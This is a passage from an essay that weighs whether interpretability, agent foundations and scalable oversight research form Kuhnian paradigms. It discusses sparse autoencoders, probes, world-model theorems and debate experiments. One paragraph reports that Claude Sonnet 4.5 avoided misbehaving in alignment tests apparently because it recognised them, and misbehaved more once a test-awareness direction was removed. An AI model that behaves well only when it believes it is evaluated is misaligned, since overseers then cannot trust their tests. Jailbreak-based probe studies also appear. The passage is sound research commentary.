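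The formula doesn't refer to the concepts that the original network uses. Researchers hoped that a dictionary which reconstructs activations from few features would contain those concepts, and many features did look strikingly meaningful. But other things also lower the loss. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with a strength of 4, and λ is 1. Encoding the true strength gives a loss of 0 + 4 = 4, while encoding 3.5 gives 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75, so the autoencoder learns to understate the strength. Researchers called this problem shrinkage and soon published several new designs that reduce it. Kuhn expects researchers in a healthy paradigm to deal with small anomalies this way.

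### Anomalies that better designs did not remove

Other problems, such as feature absorption, proved harder to solve. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that begin with S and one for this particular word. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs both to reconstruct the activation, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reconstructs it perfectly with a strength of √2, at a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "begins with S" feature is active for most words that begin with S but not for "short". Designs that penalise the number of active features favour the same dictionary, because it uses one feature for "short" instead of two. Anyone who used the "begins with S" feature as a detector would miss some words that begin with S, and the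 feature's description would not indicate this.

Feature splitting means that the number of features researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they choose before training. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, and a larger one might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Small dictionaries also miss some features altogether, but making them larger does not produce a set of basic elements, because researchers have found that features in large dictionaries can often be broken down further.

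Williams and colleagues point out that splitting is a problem only if there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs or cells depending on their question, without asking which is the real level. By the same reasoning, one punctuation feature might be right for one purpose and ten for another. This argument answers splitting well but absorption less well, because a "begins with S" feature that is inactive for "short" is misleading at any level of detail.

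Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion to two uses of the word. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, or what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Two researchers could disagree about how many features a model has because they are counting different things. Separating the two meanings would help, but researchers would still have to explain what makes a direction represent the bridge instead of, say, San Francisco landmarks in general.

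Kola Ayonrinde and others proposed repairing the objective itself by replacing the sparsity penalty with the number of bits needed to describe an activation, so that a huge dictionary is penalized even if few of its features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that this prevents unwanted splitting and gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Sharkey knew of the proposal in 2025 but still listed splitting among the unsolved anomalies, so other researchers evidently did not consider the problem solved.

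### Tests on practical tasks

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether autoencoders improve the probes that researchers train to read properties from activations. The tests used activations from Gemma 2 9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had been on a front page. An ordinary probe reads the whole activation, while the paper's autoencoder probes read only the autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them.

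The team imitated someone who doesn't know which method will work best. They trained ordinary probes in five ways, chose the best one for each task using validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. Then they repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the options. When training data were plentiful, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

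The team also tested autoencoders in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful features should help keep a probe from learning the wrong thing. The autoencoders did not help on average when probes were trained on as few as two examples, when one answer was far more common than the other, or when up to half the labels were flipped at random. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the autoencoders often did worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

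Irrelevant features caused part of this failure. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one about the materials of scientific experiments. When the team kept only the most relevant feature, the probe's score on the altered test rose by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that was closer to alignment. They trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, using 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

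| What the probe read | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | Nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on prompts like the training ones, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation | Significantly worse than the whole activation on unfamiliar prompts |

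The last row suggests that the autoencoder lost information about harmful intent. Training it further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or has one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

The autoencoders' features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Correcting this difference may have helped the ordinary probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover similar flaws.

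The two studies are less independent than they look. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results from other groups' attempts to use autoencoders to remove dangerous knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into autoencoder research and suggested that the field had put too much into it, but they did not call autoencoders useless. Probing also favours competing methods in one respect, because it tests whether a method can find a property that the researcher has already named and labelled. The main attraction of an autoencoder is that it might find something nobody had thought to look for.

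### A crisis within a paradigm

Sharkey thinks these results started a crisis. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he divides the field's history into waves, small paradigms inside a larger one that he thinks the field inherited from neuroscience. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual units. Many doubted that networks contained any interpretable structure, so simply documenting some was a contribution. But researchers had trouble explaining units that respond to several unrelated things. From 2022, they explained these units by superposition and used sparse autoencoders to disentangle them.

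According to Sharkey, that second wave has accumulated more anomalies than it can handle. Besides splitting, absorption and the missing definition, he mentions features that need more than one dimension and features whose arrangement nobody can explain. Models also spread some representations over several layers or attention heads. Researchers have proposed a partial solution for each anomaly, but the solutions do not fit together. He says that discontent had been growing and that Smith and colleagues' study was the last straw. He adds that some researchers remain committed to autoencoders and are still making progress with them.

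If Sharkey is right that the field is in crisis, the sceptics are wrong to call it preparadigmatic, since a crisis needs an existing paradigm. But open argument about fundamentals is weak evidence either way, because Kuhn expected it both in a crisis and before a first paradigm. Better evidence for Sharkey is that researchers made predictions definite enough for a result to contradict them. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe with few features would ignore misleading details and so work better on unfamiliar prompts, and they recognised at once that the result went against this prediction.

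Still, the comparison with Kuhn's crises is generous. Astronomers predicted planetary positions with Ptolemy's system for centuries before they lost confidence in it. The wave of autoencoder research had lasted about three years, and its successes mostly consisted of showing that features looked meaningful. It might be more accurate to say that autoencoders were a promising candidate for a paradigm but fell short of expectations.

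Sharkey's own candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. He has an interest in the outcome, since he helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field and now works on their possible replacement. The method writes all the network's weights, θ, as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

A network's weights can be split into components in infinitely many ways. Researchers look for components that add up exactly to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Take a tiny network that turns the inputs (x, y) into (2x, 3y). One decomposition has a component that doubles x and another that triples y. For the input (1, 0), the network gives (2, 0), and deleting the component that triples y changes nothing. Another decomposition has components that compute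 (x + y, x + y) and (x − y, 2y − x). These also add up to (2x, 3y), but for the input (1, 0) they give (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the network needs both. Researchers prefer the first decomposition because each component has a separate job. Similarly, the component of a language model that stores the fact that the sky is blue should be removable whenever the text has nothing to do with the sky.

Decomposing a network's weights into components would, in theory, deal with several anomalies at once. The components must add up to the original weights, so none of the network's machinery can be missing, and there is a limit to how finely anyone can divide it. A component can also extend over several layers. The approach also defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

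Sharkey wrote in mid-2025 that the method was not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it resolves the anomalies, and that it certainly did not amount to a third wave yet. That December, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, still described it as a promising alternative in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A new paradigm would also need other researchers to agree on it, and by then some of the most prominent were moving toward a different approach.

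### Google DeepMind changes its goal

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, who leads the team, had already moved away from that hope by his July interview with Rob Wiblin. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the network, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

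The team's reasons were that models now do things worth explaining, such as noticing when someone is testing them, and that reverse-engineering had been disappointing. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. Larger autoencoders keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and the remaining error shows no sign of going away. Models also now write out long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single step explains much less of what they do. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but said it learned far more about autoencoders from trying them on tasks.

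Its main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They obtained the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The team doubts this happened, but thinks researchers should check for it.

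The new approach looks more like an adoption of machine learning's standards than a change of paradigm. Machine learning researchers ordinarily judge one another's methods by comparing their scores with those of simpler baselines, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues described people with that background asking for such benchmarks. Google DeepMind's team wants even ambitious reverse-engineering to meet this standard. It also accepts successful predictions as proxy tasks, such as the prediction that removing one direction will stop a model from refusing requests. Such predictions are falsifiable, as Olah and colleagues wanted claims to be. Kuhn held that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it, and the team offers no new account of what networks contain. It still uses probes and steering, as well as autoencoders for exploring a model without a definite question.

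The team does resemble Kuhn's engineers more than his normal scientists in that it starts from urgent problems. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to something like this in a comment on the announcement. He argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before they had come up with them. He feared that people who choose only projects with a foreseeable benefit will miss such discoveries. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt to understand something fundamental about intelligence, and thought the pragmatic kind might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

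Rohin Shah, one of Smith's co-authors at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from incremental work, and that much of what Ngo called engineering is what most people would call science. Kuhn partly supports both of them. He describes normal science as mostly incremental, which fits Shah's reply, but he also says its practitioners can ignore whether their work is useful, a question Google DeepMind's researchers now put first. Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about whether partial understanding will be enough to make advanced AI safe. Shah expects it to reduce the risk substantially, while Ngo thinks that would require luck.

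Another commenter welcomed the announcement, arguing in Kuhn's terms that a field shows it has become paradigmatic by solving tasks like these. This praise for the strategy also implies that interpretability had not yet done so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues instead that if interpretability methods always have to compete on the same score with methods that need fewer resources, research will survive because it scored well rather than because it produced understanding.

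Gao defended the original goal of a full explanation. He argued that such an explanation is more likely to remain valid when models change, and that researchers can measure progress towards one by deleting everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the model still works. A 2022 study explained how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after text like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, as he partly admits, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of explaining an existing one.

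Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones. Few people want to write a paper that meets a stricter standard, because its result may look no more impressive than an earlier one. Gao wants the field to value rigour more. One reader doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, since it contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind.

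### Methods without laws

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position between Sharkey's and the sceptics'. They think interpretability has begun to become a genuine field, with principles, problems and methods that many of its members share, but has few general laws. They compare someone who catalogues a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

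One of the qualities they look for in an explanation is that it connects separate observations. They measure this as:

CoEx(E) = log P(x | E) − Σ log P(x_i | E)

Here P(x | E) is the probability of all the observations together under the explanation E, and P(x_i | E) is the probability of a single observation. Suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2 but implies that a model always has both or neither. The probability of seeing both is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent, so the explanation scores log₂(2) = 1 bit. Circuit research does badly by this standard because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and seldom ask how circuits combine. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks.

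Interpretability's lack of laws does not rule it out as normal science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a field can do normal science without laws, although they believe fields with laws have tended to advance faster. Biologists name species and trace mechanisms under a shared paradigm, and Kuhn gave exemplars priority over laws.

Their more damaging evidence is that the field had no accepted rule for choosing between conflicting explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality*, one of the studies that extended the modular-addition analysis to other group operations, proposed a mechanism for how a small network performs the task. A later group studied the same task and proposed a different mechanism. Both accounts appeared valid but contradict each other, even though answers should be easiest to check in a toy model.

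### Interpretability on the five markers

| Marker | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problems | Partial | Researchers share lists of open problems but disagree about whether full reverse-engineering is possible or worth attempting |
| Exemplars | Strong | Newcomers learn from curve detectors, induction heads and modular addition, and apply the same analysis elsewhere |
| Shared instruments and standards | Strong for instruments, weak for standards | Most groups use patching, probes and autoencoders, but they disagree about what a successful explanation must achieve |
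| Cumulative results | Partial | New tools build on old ones, but researchers also rediscover earlier results and leave conflicting explanations unresolved |
| Recognised anomalies | Strong | Supporters and critics of autoencoders name many of the same failures |

The score for cumulative results could reasonably be higher. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which findings about networks' internals led to better networks, such as new language model designs that drew on the discovery of induction heads. This is fairly strong evidence because people who only wanted a better model found the results useful.

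The weak score for standards matters most, because without agreed standards researchers can't tell when they have solved a puzzle. Today, an explanation of part of a language model might satisfy someone who wants meaningful features, fail Google DeepMind's comparison with a simple probe, and score zero on the strictest of Gao's measures. The field has the equipment and worked examples of a normal science, but until researchers agree on which of these tests counts, they can be sure they have solved a puzzle only in some very small networks.

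## How agent foundations compares

Agent foundations researchers can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, which gives them a stricter standard for results than any in interpretability. They find it much harder to agree on what to prove theorems about.

### Altair's account of the agenda

Alex Altair, who runs a small research group called Dovetail, compares his own field with math and science in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Scientists look for theories that explain what they observe, and mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but works almost entirely with mathematics. He thinks this can work because agency is substrate-independent, meaning it doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. However, researchers have not yet settled which substrate-independent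 thing they are looking for, so they are still choosing their mathematical objects.

He reads mathematics, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems, and he says he has never felt that he needed an experiment. The powerful agents that worry him do not exist, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. In August 2025 he wrote that existing AI models are no substitute because they don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

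In most sciences, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks the situation with AI is closer to the reverse, because researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what will follow from them. For example, they want to know what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence, in which agents with different goals seek the same means, such as resources and power. So he thinks the field lacks understanding, not data. He believes that decades of living among agents and intensive discussion with other researchers have given him enough information about agency. Chemistry was different, because too many theories of matter fit everyday experience for anyone to have worked it out from that alone.

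His model is computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate in principle. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' experience suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have, without first inventing the transistor. Similarly, researchers have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing, though no one has yet built a full quantum computer.

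Altair does not think this applies to the rest of AI safety. Researchers who study how to interpret existing models, or how those models are dangerous, can usefully experiment on them, and he calls their research "much more like a standard science". If he is right, agent foundations looks less like normal science because of its subject, and that won't change much as capable AI systems become more common.

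### Humans and current models as test cases

In the longest reply to Altair, a critic objects that researchers already have two kinds of agent to study. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and current AI models are somewhat intelligent, somewhat agentic and easy to experiment on. A theory that covers neither might not cover the first dangerous AI either. The critic also thinks some data are missing. People fit the description of an agent in only some respects, and a useful theory would have to identify which.

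The critic also argues that a definition's elegance is weak evidence that it applies to AI. People remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that never did. Computation may also be an unusually lucky case of an intuitive idea with a neat formalisation. Many other intuitive ideas have resisted one, and nobody knows yet whether agency will.

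Another commenter defended theory by pointing out that Einstein and Galileo reached some of their most important concepts through thought experiments, and that Schrödinger predicted hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate doesn't count against theory in particular. The critic answered that scientists then tested and corrected those ideas, while someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong.

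This answer is convincing for finished theories but less so for the stage Altair says he has reached. He explained that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. "But I don't even have one yet", he wrote, after a little over three years of work. The examples from physics therefore only partly support him. Einstein's thought experiments led to predictions that astronomers could check, but nobody can say when agent foundations will produce comparable ones.

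Altair's computing example also has a historical problem. He wrote that Alan Turing developed computability theory so that people could build better computers. Two commenters pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that his practical work came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction makes Turing a poor model for research with a practical purpose, but a good example of abstract work that became useful anyway.

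The discussion produced one testable claim. A participant had predicted that language models would be reasonably good, without being trained to, at imitating the universal distribution, an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. The participant said that they apparently are, but called the evidence very loose. Still, the prediction shows that at least some ideas from this tradition could be proved wrong by tests on current models.

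### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could be good at many tasks without having learned how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent cannot avoid having one, under these assumptions:

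- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), and there is some route from every state to every other.
- The agent sees which state it is in. It never acts at random, and chooses its action according to its goal and what has happened so far.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
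- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

The theorem says that someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate, P̂, of every probability P in the environment. The error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of depth 50, and within about 0.03 for one that can handle depth 500. A more reliable agent, or one that can pursue longer goals, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

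The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot might face a door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer asks the robot either to press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a right button and then have it open more than k times. The robot's first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect robot will press the right button when k is 2 and the left button when k is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens on between about 26% and 36% of pushes. A longer series of pushes would narrow the range.

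The long series matters because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. Even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can recover them from its behaviour.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, so no experiment could refute it. Researchers can still test how well the recovery works on agents that violate those assumptions. The team trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula did not guarantee any accuracy. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

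This method needs only the agent's behaviour, so an outsider could in principle use it on a model whose weights are private. Interpretability researchers usually look for world models in a network's activations. Their probes might find knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which the behavioural method could miss. The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent consults that model when it plans.

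### What happened when another researcher extended it

Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail weakened several of the assumptions eight months later, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). Agents that act at random must still contain a model of their environment if δ is below 1/2, although the estimate is less accurate. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing can be learned from its choice. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, choices between two sequences are enough, while the original proof used a great many. The error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

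The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe their environment, which Richens and colleagues had left as an open question. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive, since it remains true even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real states of the environment and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random has as good a chance of achieving them as any other. The agent only has to work out at the start which of the two outcomes is more likely, and it may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. The theorem would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and it might also fail if slow success were penalized.

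Someone who wants to apply the theorem to AI systems therefore has to decide which kind of goal describes them. The mathematics is valid for both kinds, so a proof can't settle the choice, but facts about the systems probably could. So agent foundations researchers may need more data, at least when they apply a theorem.

### Attempts to find a paradigm

In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth writes that the title phrase signals membership in the research culture around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People usually use it to argue for delaying AI development until researchers have done certain mathematics, particularly in learning theory and decision theory. Wyeth is deeply involved in this culture but isn't sure the phrase is true.

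In a discussion of the phrase, one participant denied that it means the field is preparadigmatic. They argued that the field has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, in which an agent chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. In their view, researchers are confused because this paradigm has anomalies and limitations, and should use the clearest of these as clues to a better paradigm, whether or not the clues seem relevant to AI safety. The other side thought researchers should concentrate on the confusions that matter for safety. Interpretability researchers have had similar arguments about whether their field is in crisis or has yet to find a paradigm, and about whether to choose problems for their usefulness.

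One commenter on Altair's essay tried to describe what a new paradigm would look like in a response that November. The commenter presented agent foundations as the process of creating a paradigm, using thought experiments to choose axioms and definitions, and suggested replacing the concept of an agent with that of an "outcome influencing system", because the danger comes from what a system does to the world, not from how clever it is.

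*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, by the pseudonymous writer Fernand0, is more about whether the field can have a paradigm at all. Fernand0 uses "paradigm" to mean a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, which is narrower than Kuhn's meaning and closer to a mathematical theory. Agency might support such a network, as computation does. Or the search for one might be confused, like looking for a single explanation of why the sky, a gemstone and a mood are blue. Fernand0 rejects the popular compromise that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding, arguing that if the field is possible, it doesn't need experiments, just as nobody improves computability theory by building a computer, and if it isn't, experimenters should work on whatever real questions remain.

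*Bunk in AF*, a post in the same sequence, adds that people can have incompatible reasons for agreeing about the evidence. Fernand0 imagines Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't. Both accept that much of its output is worthless. Alice thinks failed attempts are normal in a preparadigmatic field, while Bob takes them as evidence that there is no field, so counting failures can't settle their disagreement.

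Fernand0's choice between two options seems too strict. One commenter replied that a theory of agency could be sound without experiments but would still have to describe today's AI systems to help with alignment. Fernand0 mostly accepted this, but added that researchers might learn to build a simpler kind of agent safely before they understand complicated ones. The two also seem to disagree partly about where the field ends. Fernand0 considers deciding which results are worth having to be outside agent foundations, but Cifuentes' two kinds of goal call for this work, and the people who prove the theorems are probably best placed to do it.

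The most widely read recent criticism is *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, by the forum user IanWS (2026). IanWS argues that researchers too often leave their assumptions implicit and build theories on top of other theories, and proposes that they state their assumptions, ideally as axioms, so that others can judge them. A defender replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that nearly all empirical safety research has unknown relevance to it. Someone else answered that current AI systems still give useful information about what kind of superintelligence people are likely to build.

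A commenter who had once given a university talk on agent foundations asked why so few people had applied its mathematics to machines that can at least imitate agency, which had existed since 2022. They wanted to know, for example, whether Gemini updates its beliefs as described by infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world. But a researcher on natural abstractions has said that anyone who tries to apply that theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused about it. They disagree about whether a theory of all agents should already be applicable to these models. The commenter's position seems more reasonable for any theory presented as covering every agent, because if Gemini doesn't update its beliefs as the theory describes, either Gemini isn't an agent in the relevant sense or the theory doesn't cover every agent.

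### Agent foundations on the five markers

| Marker | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed problems | Partial | Researchers share a list of confusions but don't agree on what would resolve them |
| Exemplars | Partial | Newcomers can learn from solved problems, but mostly within one programme |
| Shared instruments and standards | Strong for proofs, weak for relevance | Anyone with the training can check a theorem, but there is no agreed test of whether it describes real agents |
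| Cumulative results | Strong within some programmes, weak between them | Researchers extend their own group's theorems more often than they combine different groups' results |
| Recognised anomalies | Weak | Some researchers see anomalies in expected utility theory, but others see a field without a paradigm |

The list of problems comes largely from *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 introduction to the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. The Alignment Forum's page on agent foundations includes questions such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full, and how it can reason when it doesn't know everything its beliefs imply. The page's suggestions for the first question are to study the abstractions that minds would use, or perhaps to develop a new theory of probability. Those would be very different kinds of answer, so the question doesn't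 yet meet Kuhn's requirement that peers be able to recognise a solution.

Altair suggested in a 2024 dialogue (Alex_Altair and Elizabeth) that people in agent foundations will generally agree on whether a framework has resolved their confusion. Mathematicians reach a similar agreement when a definition catches on. But this standard is risky in a small community that already thinks alike, and outsiders can't check it.

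LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, a list of posts on the subject, shows both progress within research programmes and the distance between them. In 2026 Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the learning-theoretic agenda, announced three papers in a series on sequence prediction. Other people working on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power, founded AIXI Labs in July. Researchers had also held conferences at Carnegie Mellon University. But the page also lists many newcomers' proposals for entirely new foundations, including one to derive alignment from thermodynamics. Anyone can post on the forum and readers mostly ignored these proposals, so they are weak evidence about the established researchers, but they suggest that newcomers don't feel obliged to start from an accepted body of work.

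The commenter who gave the university talk thought the field had no good way of building on progress even when someone made it. The world-model theorem is a counterexample, since one group adopted another's definitions and proof. It also improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which was presented as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the disorder of its environment must behave deterministically.

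The scores fit Kuhn's later description of competing schools that each have their own paradigm. They also partly support the 2022 respondent who called agent foundations paradigmatic within its own community, although it has more than one community.

### Access, checkability and audience

Agent foundations differs from interpretability in access, checkability and audience. Its researchers can't examine the powerful agents they are most concerned about, have no known right answer to check a definition of agency against, and write mainly for a small community. Any one of these differences could explain much of the gap in scores, and they may also cause one another, so this comparison can't show which of them matters.

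The theorem by Richens and colleagues helps a little to separate these factors. The team works at Google DeepMind and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so a theorem about agents can reach the same audience as a paper about circuits. The researchers had full access to the small agents they trained, and others can check the proof more conclusively than they can check any explanation of a language model. But a reader can accept every step and still doubt that an agent in a world with 20 states much resembles a dangerous AI. Checkable answers probably help a field only when its members already agree that the question is the right one. A single theorem is little evidence for this, and agendas that involve experiments on the same language models that interpretability researchers study should offer a cleaner comparison.

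## How scalable oversight compares

Scalable oversight researchers experiment on the same language models as interpretability researchers, but their results are hard to score because their subject includes cases where neither the supervisor nor anyone else can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Researchers get around this by choosing tasks with known answers and hiding the answers from the supervisor. Ajeya Cotra suggested the basic design in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. The model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, people without medical training might use a model to answer medical questions. They can ask it to explain or criticise its answers, but they can't consult a doctor. Doctors then mark the results, and if the untrained people did about as well as doctors would have, the method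 of supervision worked. In many recent experiments, a weaker model replaces the untrained people and an answer key replaces the doctors.

### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the experiments of 2023 and 2024, judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

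The early results were uneven. In 2022, one- and two-turn debates between people about reading-comprehension questions did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when human debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, but not when GPT-4 did the debating. In 2024, debate between stronger models did beat consultancy with hidden passages. Another study that year, led by Zachary Kenton, let judges see everything the debaters saw and found much weaker benefits. Some of the earlier gains had probably come from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see, rather than from helping the judge reason.

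In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge also saw the whole problem. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither debater had to defend a position it would not have chosen, which made consultancy a fairer baseline. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

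In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

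People seem to gain from debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments used pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main comparison, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while the accuracy of judges who heard a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

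That is a real improvement, but judges who read a debate still chose the wrong statement about two times in five. When some judges were also asked about a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues count this as a benefit that transfers, but their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

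### Training a model by debate

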